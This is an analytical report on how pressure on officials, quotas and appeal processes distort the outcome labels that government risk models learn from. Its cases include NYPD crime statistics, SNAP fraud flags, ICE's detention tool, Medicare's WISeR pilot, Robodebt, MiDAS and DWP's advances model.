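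Of the main cases below, only police forecasting clearly involves systems that learn from the records in question, so any effect on learning in the other cases is an inference. The immigration agency edited its detention tool by hand, and the checks behind the food aid dispute look like fixed rules. Medicare's contractors may use machine learning, but the pilot's payment rules do not cover retraining.

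### Crime figures that the police altered

In a survey, more than a hundred retired New York police captains and higher-ranking officers said that pressure to reduce crime every year had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) reports that some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, and that some officers planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. Later, an independent audit commissioned by the department confirmed the manipulation of crime statistics.

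Pressure to record fewer complaints and pressure to make more arrests would distort a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people are robbed in each of two precincts, and the commander of the first talks 20 victims out of filing a complaint. The records then show 80 robberies in the first precinct and 100 in the second, so a forecast trained on complaints supports sending more patrols to the second. If officers in the first precinct also make 30 baseless drug arrests to fill a quota, a forecast trained on arrests supports sending more patrols to the first. Testing either forecast against the following month's records would not expose the problem if the same officers were still distorting those records.

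Richardson and colleagues examined 13 jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or illegal practices. In nine, data from the period of misconduct were available to the predictive systems. Those data could have changed the forecasts, but their availability does not prove that they did. The link is most direct in Chicago, where such data went into the city's system. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the authorities had disclosed too little about their systems for anyone to assess the risk properly.

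Reforms may not remove the problem, because courts focus on officers' conduct and pay little attention to the records it left behind. A police force that has stopped planting evidence can still train a model on the arrests that resulted from it.

Richardson and colleagues quote an opposing view from Brantingham, one of the researchers on the Los Angeles trial, who wants police to detect and correct biases in their data instead of rejecting the data out of hand. This could work for some distortions, such as when an officer records a robbery as a lesser offence, because an auditor can reread the file. But if a victim never files a complaint, the auditor has no file to check.

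England and Wales had a similar problem with recording. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its "National Statistics" quality mark from police-recorded crime figures because of doubts about how reliably forces recorded crime, though the figures remained official statistics. A model trained on these figures would treat an unrecorded crime as one that never happened. Household surveys like the one in Bogotá can reveal some of these unrecorded crimes, since police commanders do not control the surveys.

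### Errors that officials counted as possible fraud

USDA's inspector general has been examining states for possible SNAP fraud. The first two states examined, Ohio and Georgia, have Republican leaders, and both disputed the results, according to a POLITICO report reproduced in Global Food Institute's *Stacy Dean Weighs In on Public Trust Amid SNAP Scrutiny* (2026).

The inspector general first questioned $59.7 million of Ohio's payments. Ohio objected that some of the flagged cases were lawful, such as children who received benefits without an adult on the case, which federal rules allow when a parent is ineligible. Inspectors had also flagged someone over 110 years old, whom Ohio showed to be alive. The estimate fell to $13.3 million, and Ohio disputed that too. Its responses imply that at most about $4.2 million, or 7% of the original amount, could have been fraud.

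A former USDA employee, speaking anonymously, said that Georgia's first figure was about $280 million and that the state's objections reduced it by "like 95 percent", which would leave roughly $14 million. The inspector general had not finished the Georgia evaluation by late July 2026.

John Walk, the inspector general, rejects the word "dispute". He says his office routinely shares preliminary figures with states and revises them as evidence comes in. The Ohio figures partly support him, because the process did remove most of the suspected fraud. Ohio's estimate isn't neutral either, because the state has an interest in a low number. But Walk said he would not change his methods for other states. He had also been a senior adviser to the agriculture secretary, who was campaigning against "significant fraud" in SNAP. His office says the evaluations began before he took up the post.

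What a later model learned would depend on whether USDA trained it on the preliminary flags or the final, corrected findings. The final findings would include only the cases that survived Ohio's objections. By Ohio's account, nearly all the money labelled as fraud in the preliminary flags was not fraud, so a model trained on them might learn to suspect children whose parents do not qualify for benefits.

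Michigan's false accusations of unemployment fraud show how much harm can follow when nobody separates fraud from error. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that the state's MiDAS system accused people without human involvement and demanded penalties of 400%. It treated innocent mistakes as fraud, and an audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. MiDAS did not have to learn from its results to cause this harm, but a model trained on its accusations could have repeated them even after Michigan switched MiDAS off.

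### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk assessment tool to help officers decide whom to detain. According to the court's summary of the complaint in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, the tool could originally recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in 2015. *Risk Assessment as Policy* dates the removal of the release option to 5 June 2017, after which the tool could recommend only detention or referral.

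Between 2013 and June 2017, ICE in New York released about 47% of the people it rated low-risk. From then until September 2019, it released 4%, according to a lawsuit quoted in Daily Kos' *Lawsuit details how ICE manipulated policy*.

The change to the tool may not have caused most of that fall. The complaint, which ACLU lawyers helped bring, alleges that the New York office adopted a blanket policy against release at about the same time. It also alleges that the office effectively treated detention recommendations as binding, and that supervisors almost always detained the people referred to them. If so, low-risk people would probably have stayed in detention even if the tool had kept its old options.

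But removing the option to recommend release did make the office's decisions look more consistent with the tool. In 2016, an officer who detained someone the tool had recommended releasing was overriding it, while in 2018 an officer who detained the same kind of person could be following its recommendation. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* argues that a record of disagreements would have been a useful warning, because the tool was supposed to discourage officers from detaining people who posed little risk.

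If ICE later trained a model on the New York records to imitate officers' decisions, the model would learn to recommend detention even for low-risk people. Training it on whether released people attended their hearings would be better, but there would be little data. The office used to release about 470 of every 1,000 people rated low-risk, and it could observe what they did. After June 2017 it released about 40 of every 1,000, and they may have been unusual cases.

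The public learned of the policy because the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested ICE's data and sued when the agency refused. In 2020 a federal judge ordered ICE's New York office to stop detaining nearly everyone it arrested and to assess people individually, according to the ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit* (2020). Daily Kos' *ICE’s New York City office forced to stop secretive no release policy* reported that the case later ended in a settlement.

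### Paying contractors a share of what Medicare does not spend

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally let doctors provide most treatments without asking for approval first. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies now review requests for certain treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, and CMS encourages them to use AI. If a doctor skips the request, a company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

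CMS has a serious argument for trying this. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for providing more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also reports that an earlier approval scheme, for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, did not harm patients' access to care or the quality of that care.

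The unusual part is how the companies earn money. For each refusal of a request that nobody overturns, CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets the payment as

payment = typical Medicare spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100% for companies with good quality scores and 90% for those with the worst, and companies are paid nothing for an approval.

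Suppose a treatment typically costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 10%. A company with a good score gets $225 for each refusal, and one with the worst score gets $202.50. The company with the good score would earn $45,000 from 200 lasting refusals, while the one with the worst score would earn $46,575 from 230. In general, a company that moved from the best multiplier to the worst would still earn more if its lasting refusals rose by more than about 11%.

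Companies face other restraints besides the multiplier. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* notes that a licensed clinician must confirm each refusal and that doctors can resubmit requests as often as they like, at the company's expense. A company loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

Several of these safeguards work only if someone contests the refusal. A doctor can resubmit the request, but can formally appeal only after providing the treatment and having Medicare deny the bill. If the doctor or patient gives up, the company keeps its fee. A model that counted every refusal that stood as correct would therefore learn partly from cases where someone gave up. Companies may also refuse requests with insufficient paperwork, so the same label could mean that a treatment was unnecessary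 or that a document was missing, as it can at Britain's DWP.

Another rule affects which cases a model would learn from. CMS exempts doctors from review if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company approves at least 90% of them. A doctor who submits exactly ten misses the exemption if two are refused. Companies earn nothing on requests from exempt doctors, which gives them a reason to refuse borderline requests. Exemptions also remove doctors with high approval rates from review, so the remaining requests would overstate how common refusals are across all doctors.

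Patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first half of 2026, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, which a reliable outcome label would have to record.

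The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained records about the start of the program. Its article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that they show widespread delays and refusals, along with reports of harm to patients. CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. It also questioned "denial patterns" at the Washington contractor. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care, and two of the companies blamed much of the trouble on a rushed start.

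The pilot is still running in early December 2026. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. Opponents will have another chance to cut off the funding when the current stopgap spending law expires on 11 December.

### Telling capture from a change of policy

Every elected government has a stake in what its agencies' systems learn, so a literal reading of the definition of capture would cover almost any new priority. Yet voters may want stricter immigration detention or less spending on doubtful treatments, and a government that promised these things may pursue them within the law. Motive is a poor test for telling capture from legitimate policy, because it is hard to prove and because a quota can spoil the labels just as badly when the manager who set it is honest.

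Four other tests are easier to apply. The table uses them on the detention tool and the Medicare pilot.

| Test | Detention tool | Medicare pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Was the change open? | No. It came to light through a records request and lawsuits | Mostly. CMS published the plan and payment formula, but released contractors' records only after a lawsuit |
| Did officials have legal authority? | Doubtful in New York, where a judge ordered individual assessments | Disputed |
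| Did they change the policy or the measurement? | Mainly the policy. ICE went on rating people as low-risk | Mainly the measurement. The coverage rules stayed the same, but the reviewers now earn money from refusals |
| Can a later government reverse it? | The tool's options, yes. The time people spent in detention, no | The payment rules, yes. The effects of missed treatment, not always |

On openness, the Medicare pilot looks much more like democratic direction than the detention tool does, because voters and legislators could read the plan six months before it began. But the detention tool does better on measurement, because ICE still recorded the low-risk people it detained as low-risk. That is why the lawsuit could show the fall from 47% to 4%. If ICE had relabelled them all as dangerous, the same detentions would have looked like a response to greater risk.

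The legal test settles only part of the question. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that CMS should have submitted the Medicare pilot to Congress before it took effect, while the health department maintained that its notice was only guidance. That dispute is about procedure, and the companies would still earn money from refusals even if CMS had followed GAO's reading. The New York order dealt with the office's practice of detaining nearly everyone, not whether ICE may edit its tool.

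The two cases are about equally reversible. A later government could restore ICE's old options or pay the Medicare companies a flat fee. But neither change would recover the missing evidence about how detained people would have behaved if released, or whether patients who went without an injection needed one.

The measurement test seems closest to the danger for a system that learns, but it is too strict by itself. Some changes to measurement are improvements, such as adding a menu entry for repaid loans at Dana's agency. CMS could also reply that doctors had a financial stake in the old arrangement. It is more worrying when a person or company gains from a particular finding, makes that finding, and leaves no independent record to check it against. New York commanders who talked victims out of filing complaints met all three conditions. The Medicare companies meet them only in part, since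 CMS audits them but nobody may contest a refusal.

A government can change its priorities without creating that combination if it records the facts separately from the judgement. Ministers might decide that Dana's agency should refuse anyone who fails to declare a payment, including a repaid loan. If officials record "repaid loan" as the reason for the refusal, a later government can reverse the policy and relabel the old cases before it retrains the model. If officials record only "fraud", the later government would have to reopen every file.

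## Do appeals and complaints reach the training data?

The agency refused Dana's rent claim because of two payments from a café owner. Suppose the café owner really was a friend paying back a loan. Dana can appeal, which is the main way people tell an agency it got their case wrong. But her appeal corrects the agency's model only if five things happen in turn. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people whom the agency wrongly refused in the same year, using an invented success rate for each step.

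| Step | How it can fail | Success rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person learns of the refusal and the reason for it | The letter goes to an old address or gives only a code | 80% | 800 |
| The person appeals in time | She finds work, borrows from her sister or assumes she would lose | 15% | 120 |
| The person wins | The café owner won't write a statement | 60% | 72 |
| Staff change the outcome label | The appeals team pays her but leaves "undeclared income" on the file | 50% | 36 |
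| The next training set uses the new label | The analyst copied the records before the appeal ended | 75% | 27 |

Only 27 of the 1,000 mistakes are labelled as mistakes in the model's training data. Dana could win her appeal, get her money and still be recorded as a successful refusal. If the agency also refused 2,000 claims correctly that year, appeals reduced the share of refusals with false labels from 33.3% to 32.7%. Perfect record-keeping would raise the number of corrections from 27 to 72, but the other 928 people would still be in the data as successful refusals.

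Agencies have lost information from appeals and complaints at several of these steps. In the cases below, much of the harm came from fixed rules, such as a formula for estimating income or a comparison with flight records. The cases are therefore evidence of how institutions handle signs of error, but not of what happens when an agency retrains a model.

### The people in Michigan who never appealed

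Few people appealed the findings of MiDAS, the Michigan system that falsely accused people of unemployment fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 of those findings and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's final count, published in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), is more useful here because it separates appealed cases from unappealed ones. It also raises the number of people accused from about 40,000 to 49,910. Appeals had settled 4,955 cases, and in another 62,784 the accused person had never appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the unappealed findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that an investigator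 had also handled.

That comes to roughly 44,000 false findings that nobody had contested. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of all the false findings.

Many of the accused had little chance to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. According to the Michigan League for Public Policy, the notices did not explain the accusation, and some people learned of it only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

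People who did appeal joined a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), one representative complained of travelling to fraud hearings only to find the case dismissed. A dismissal may help the accused person, but if nobody rules on whether there was fraud, it gives an analyst no reliable label.

The judges who heard these appeals were probably the first officials to treat many of the findings as failures. They upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of the appeals the auditor examined. The agency began to require staff review in August 2015, 22 months after the false findings began. Its officials should have known of a serious fault in MiDAS's data more than a year before that, according to records described by Government Technology. The agency began re-examining old cases after federal officials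 and a congressman, Sander Levin, raised concerns, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. It finished re-examining them in August 2017, nearly four years after the first findings.

### Australian rulings that the department did not follow

Hundreds of people in Australia successfully appealed against debts under the Robodebt scheme, but the department kept using the same method. The scheme was meant to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and lived on benefits for the other half would average A$500 a fortnight, and so would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The department demanded repayment unless people could disprove the figure.

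The Australian judge Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, summarised the Royal Commission's findings on the tribunal that heard the appeals. Between 2016 and 2022, its members made 431 first-level decisions that questioned averaging as proof of a debt, while about 114 decisions accepted it. The department did not challenge the adverse decisions, but kept its method on the grounds that the tribunal's members disagreed with each other. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission gave the 114 decisions less weight because they had not considered the relevant law, unlike the best-known ruling against averaging.

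Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made that ruling in March 2017. He held that averaging was unlawful, and ruled the same way four more times that year. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for challenging his first decision, but the department did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme.

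The rulings were easy to ignore because they were kept private. The tribunal held its first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, though it usually published those at the next level. In May 2018, someone in the department recommended against challenging one ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena", according to Kyrou.

The complaints process failed as well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was operating within the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

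The department's own lawyers were the first to identify the problem, advising in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The government abandoned the method only after the Solicitor-General gave similar advice in September 2019, almost five years after the lawyers' warning and two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

Even if a department recorded every ruling accurately, its training data could still be wrong. Each successful appeal changes one person's debt, but the fault lay in a formula the department had used for everyone. If an analyst corrected 431 labels and trained a model on all the other debts, the model would still learn that irregular earnings are a sign of overpayment. Somebody would have to apply the ruling to every debt the department had calculated the same way.

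The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials tell senior staff about important tribunal decisions and that the tribunal's successor publish them. Kyrou believes these and other reforms would have led the tribunal to act by March 2017. The reforms should help rulings reach the people in charge, but an analyst would still have to turn each ruling into new labels.

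### When Dutch courts upheld the mistake

The Dutch childcare benefits affair poses a harder problem, because the courts kept siding with the tax office. The office paid parents an allowance towards childcare. Under its "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could not account for part of the cost might have to repay the full amount. One critic, quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), gave the example of someone who had to repay €10,000 because they could not justify €10.

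The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing approach, and tax officials then gave the courts' approval as one reason for not changing it. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, concludes that the courts helped keep the rules harsher than the law required. It also criticises officials for giving incomplete information, including in files for court cases, to achieve particular legal or political results. Judges may therefore have upheld some decisions without seeing evidence that favoured the parents.

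Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of several hundred families. The Council of State changed its position in October 2019 and apologised to parents in 2021.

If the tax office had trained a model on appeal results during those years, the lost appeals would have made the wrong labels look more reliable. The official's decision and the judge's would have seemed like independent sources, but both would have followed the same interpretation of the law.

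Relabelling the old cases would also require more detail than "repay" or "do not repay". The court's own review, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Raad van State, 2021), distinguishes parents who had shown none of their childcare costs, some of them, or only part of their own contribution. A model trained on a single repayment label could not treat these parents differently, even if a new policy did.

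The scheme to compensate for the mistakes has its own backlog. By early September 2024, it had received about 12,000 objections and settled only 3,600, according to Leiden University's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024).

### Phone calls about child benefit

Britain corrected its error much faster, before most formal appeals had begun. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit. In August 2025 it began a large exercise that used Home Office flight records to find claimants who had moved abroad. When staff opened an enquiry, they immediately suspended payments and asked the claimant to prove that they still lived in Britain.

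In an earlier pilot, experienced staff had first checked payroll tax records and removed people who were clearly still working in Britain. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC dropped this check for the larger exercise because it had to use temporary staff and considered the check too complicated for them. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. They included people who had cancelled a trip, flown out and come home by ferry, or flown from Northern Ireland and returned over the land border.

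HMRC's performance measures covered ineligible claims and money saved, but did not directly measure what happened to eligible families. HMRC did count phone calls, which rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. Formal complaints about Child Benefit did not increase. Claimants therefore identified the failure first, by phone, and MPs and journalists took it up in mid-October. HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks, about three months after the exercise began. It brought back a simpler payroll check and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

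Compensation would have been a poor measure of the harm. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, about one payment for every 280 eligible families. It had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible by late July, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026).

The letter also shows how much the recorded outcomes depend on when someone looks at them:

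| Month | Closed as eligible | Closed as ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

HMRC closed most of the eligible cases first and most of the ineligible ones after the new year. An analyst who built a training set from closed cases in December would have concluded that the flight records were wrong 92% of the time. Two months later, the figure would have been 59%. Then the number of ineligible cases began to fall, as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

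The mistakes led HMRC to change how it picks cases, although people made the changes by hand. Of 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who received enquiries, 744 (90%) were eligible. HMRC now leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travel to Ireland, and since March 2026 it has checked payroll records before it contacts anyone. It also gives people at least a month to reply before suspending their payments.

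Marks reports that almost half of the cases closed since the restart were ineligible, compared with 39% before. That might be a real improvement, but only about 650 of nearly 4,100 new enquiries had closed by then, and the share could change as much as it did the first time.

### What to do with a won appeal

Appeals have their own selective labels problem, because people who appeal differ from those who don't. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 claims from each of two groups and refuses 100 in each, half of them wrongly. In the first group, 40% of the wrongly refused people appeal and win. In the second, where fewer people have advisers or speak the language well, only 10% do. After staff correct the labels, 80 claims in the first group and 95 in the second are still labelled as wrong, although only 50 in each group should have been refused.

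Both groups have 50 claims that are really wrong, and every correction was right, but the corrected data make the second group look almost a fifth riskier. A model retrained on the old labels would at least have treated the two groups alike.

Appeals also correct mistakes in only one direction. Someone wrongly refused food aid under SNAP has a reason to appeal, but someone who receives too much does not. Adding appeal results to the data can therefore remove false positives, such as wrongful refusals, but will not reveal false negatives, such as overpayments.

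Even when someone wins, the right label depends on the reason. Dana might win in several ways:

| Why Dana won | What it shows | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
| The official misread her bank statement | The refusal was wrong on the evidence | Change it |
| The café owner wrote to confirm the loan | She was entitled, but the official could not have known | Change it, without counting it as an official's mistake |
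| The agency missed a deadline | Nothing about her claim | Leave the case out |
| The tribunal ruled that repaid loans are not income | The agency's rule was wrong | Change it for her and everyone refused for the same reason |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency noted that people often presented facts at hearings that it had not seen before. A model that predicts entitlement should still learn from those cases, because similar applicants may also have documents that nobody has asked for. But it would be unfair to use the same results to judge how carefully officials read the original files.

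Some reversals change only part of a finding. In most of the Michigan cases that reviewers reversed, the person had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. If the training data had only a fraud label, the reversal would change it to "no fraud", and an analyst might then treat the payment as correct. Separate labels for overpayment and intent would prevent that mistake.

Correcting mistakes quickly can also produce doubtful labels. HMRC let claimants confirm by phone that they were eligible, without sending documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 14,400 families may not have been eligible. That risk was reasonable because it let HMRC restore payments quickly, but an analyst should know which cases staff closed this way.

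### Sending corrections back to the model

The prison service for England and Wales has a working version of the last two steps. When a prison successfully challenges a grade, the service keeps that grade for training later versions of its model. Prison staff know the system and deal with it regularly, so they are probably much more likely than benefit claimants to challenge a mistake. The service's monthly random checks can also catch mistakes that no prison has challenged.

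A benefits agency could do something similar by re-examining a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Michigan eventually reviewed all 62,784 of its unappealed cases and reversed about 70% of them. A random sample of 200 would have put that figure between roughly 64% and 76%, and the agency could have drawn one within months of switching MiDAS on. The reviewers would need to be free to question the rule as well as its application, because Dutch officials applying "all or nothing" to a random sample would have confirmed most of the demands.

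## Can an outsider check what changed when a system is retrained?

An outsider can check an update only if the agency keeps the old version and lets someone examine it. The public can find out why DWP decided to retrain its Universal Credit advances model, but not what the retraining changed.

Suppose Dana's agency retrains its model and an application just like hers now scores 0.38 instead of 0.31. New cases could have caused the rise, or a new entry in the officials' menu, a programmer's edit or plain chance. To tell these apart, an auditor needs an audit trail, meaning records that show what changed, when, why and on whose authority. It should contain:

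1. The old model and the new one, in a form that still runs, with their thresholds and any rules around them.
2. A fixed copy of each training set. The live database won't do, because staff keep correcting old cases.
3. The written definition of the outcome label that each version learned from.
4. Both versions' results on one unchanged test set, broken down by group.
5. The reason for the change, written down before anyone saw the results. Otherwise the agency can pick whichever figure happened to improve.
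6. The person who approved it.
7. A note in every case file of the version that scored the case. If the agency later finds a fault in one version, this is how it finds the people affected.

### Equal accuracy, different people

Suppose the agency tests both versions on the same 10,000 past claims, of which 8,000 came from employees and 2,000 from self-employed people. In each group, 5% of the claims are wrong.

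| Result on the test set | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong claims found, out of 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Employees flagged needlessly | 160 of 7,600 (2.1%) | 40 of 7,600 (0.5%) |
| Self-employed people flagged needlessly | 40 of 1,900 (2.1%) | 160 of 1,900 (8.4%) |
| Employees' wrong claims missed | 240 of 400 | 280 of 400 |
| Self-employed people's wrong claims missed | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

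The agency could truthfully announce that accuracy has not changed, even though self-employed people with correct claims are now four times as likely to face a check. The new version makes 80 fewer mistakes about employees and 80 more about the self-employed, so the total is unchanged. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, since a model that flagged nobody would also score 95%.

Figures for each group can hide changes too. Suppose the two versions each flag 400 people but agree on only 100 of them, so 300 people have lost a flag and 300 others have gained one. A third version could match the old one in every row of the table and still flag 400 entirely different people, which only a case-by-case comparison would reveal.

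Some of the turnover may be due to chance, because many training methods start from random numbers. An auditor can measure this by training the old version twice on the same data with different starting numbers. If the two copies share 380 of their 400 flags, chance does not explain why the new version shares only 100 with the old one. If the copies share only 120, the model was unstable before the update.

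An auditor who has both training sets and both label definitions can also change the cases and the definition separately. The old version flags 80 self-employed people. Suppose training on the new cases under the old definition raises this to 100, and adopting the new definition raises it to 240. Then 140 of the 160 extra flags come from the decision to change what counts as wrong, and only 20 from a change in the claims. The agency should label the test set under both definitions, because each version will tend to score better under the definition it was trained on.

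### What the public can see of the advances model

The table compares the seven items with DWP's transparency record for the advances model, published on 16 December 2025, and its fairness assessment from July 2025.

| What an auditor needs | What DWP has published in these documents |
|---|---|
| Both models | The general type of model. DWP withholds its name, version and architecture |
| Both training sets | DWP withholds their description, size, collection and cleaning |
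| Definition of the label | A short phrase, "historic Advances outcome data" |
| Both versions' results on one test set | Ratios by group for one version, from a single year's requests |
| Reason for the change | Yes. DWP wanted to reduce disparities by age and nationality and make the model more effective |
| Who approved it | The post responsible for the model, but not who approved the retraining |
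| Version that scored each case | Nothing |

The British rules allow these gaps. Government departments have had to publish such records since February 2024, but they may generally leave out anything that freedom of information law would let them withhold, according to *Decision notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law. DWP published its first record a year after the rule took effect and wanted to choose when to release even the list of planned records. The ICO ordered it to disclose the list.

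In a heavily redacted data protection assessment, DWP wrote that the model had previously learned from older claims that a fraud investigator had judged to be fraudulent or not. If DWP trained a later version on employees' refusals instead, it replaced a fairly demanding definition of failure with a looser one. Nobody can tell from the published documents whether it did.

The data protection assessment also limited how long the training data could be kept to 14 months, in line with the department's retention policy. That protects claimants' privacy, but an auditor comparing two versions trained two years apart would not have the older data. One compromise would be for the National Audit Office to hold a sealed copy with names removed. The assessment also allows the model's inputs to change during maintenance, and DWP promised to update the document only if there was "a material difference",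 which DWP itself would judge.

DWP has promised a new fairness analysis after the retraining. It based its last one on all the requests scored in a single financial year, and it expects to keep revising its method. If the new analysis also uses a single year's requests, the model, the applicants and the measure may all have changed since the last one. Running the old and new versions of the model on the same past requests would give a clean comparison.

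### Would fraudsters use the details?

DWP argues that if it disclosed details of its systems, criminals would study them and adapt. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, now head of research at the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, asked for the data protection assessments of DWP's counter-fraud systems that used profiling or machine learning. DWP withheld them, then released edited versions. Hurfurt took the case to the First-tier Tribunal and lost in March 2026 (*Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*, 2026).

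The tribunal accepted that criminals change their behaviour when they know where the authorities are looking, as a thief avoids an area with cameras, but it was less impressed by DWP's evidence. DWP supplied press reports about two gangs that had used stolen identities or forged documents, but nothing suggested that either gang had used information about DWP's systems. The tribunal did not give DWP's own opinion significant weight and criticised how poorly the assessments set out the risks. During the hearing, DWP released more text and its risk scores. Hurfurt lost partly because most of the remaining redactions did not concern AI, bias or automated decisions, so releasing them would have added little to public understanding of them.

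Big Brother Watch replies in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that DWP has treated even coding languages as too sensitive to publish and now withholds some information it once released. The group wants the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports Amnesty International's argument that people cannot change their race or disability to cheat a system. This is true of people applying as themselves, but less so of someone using a stolen identity.

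A list of the facts that raise a score, with their weights, would be useful to a fraudster, but it is much harder to see how anyone could exploit a version number or the job title of the person who approved an update. The tribunal was more cautious about dates. It thought that the date of an assessment reveals nothing by itself but could, combined with other details, show whether an operation was still running.

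DWP's conduct suggests that it kept more secret than it needed to. It blacked out the affected age groups in a February 2024 fairness analysis, and officials said this was to stop people gaming the system, Computer Weekly reported. In July 2025, DWP published ratios for every age group. The planned retraining may have made the old figures less useful to fraudsters, but only 17 months had passed.

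Requests for information are a slow substitute for an audit trail. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 requests about DWP's automated fraud detection, all made through one public website since 2018. DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part. In four cases it released documents only after a complaint to the ICO, so people who had asked for the same information but not complained did not get it.

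Agencies can also refuse a request because answering it would cost too much. The ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2026) upheld DWP's refusal of a request about its algorithms on that ground. The tribunal reached a similar result over an algorithm that decides the order in which people on older benefits get notices to move to Universal Credit. DWP held more information than the ICO had found, but retrieving it would have exceeded the cost limit, according to Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner*. Those requests may have been very broad, but an agency that filed the seven items together at each update could answer a question about that update cheaply.

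### Inspection behind closed doors

An inspector who can see secret material can check an update without revealing anything to fraudsters. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) tried this with the advances model before closing the matter in August 2026. The information it discussed with the Department for Work and Pensions, partly on a site visit, was classified, so the IMA published only a general assurance about nationality.

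The inspection shows that secrecy need not rule out scrutiny, but the IMA asked about discrimination by nationality, not about what had changed between two versions. It did not publish which version it had examined. Its confidence also rested partly on documents that anyone can read, including DWP's fairness assessment and transparency record and reports by the National Audit Office and the ICO.

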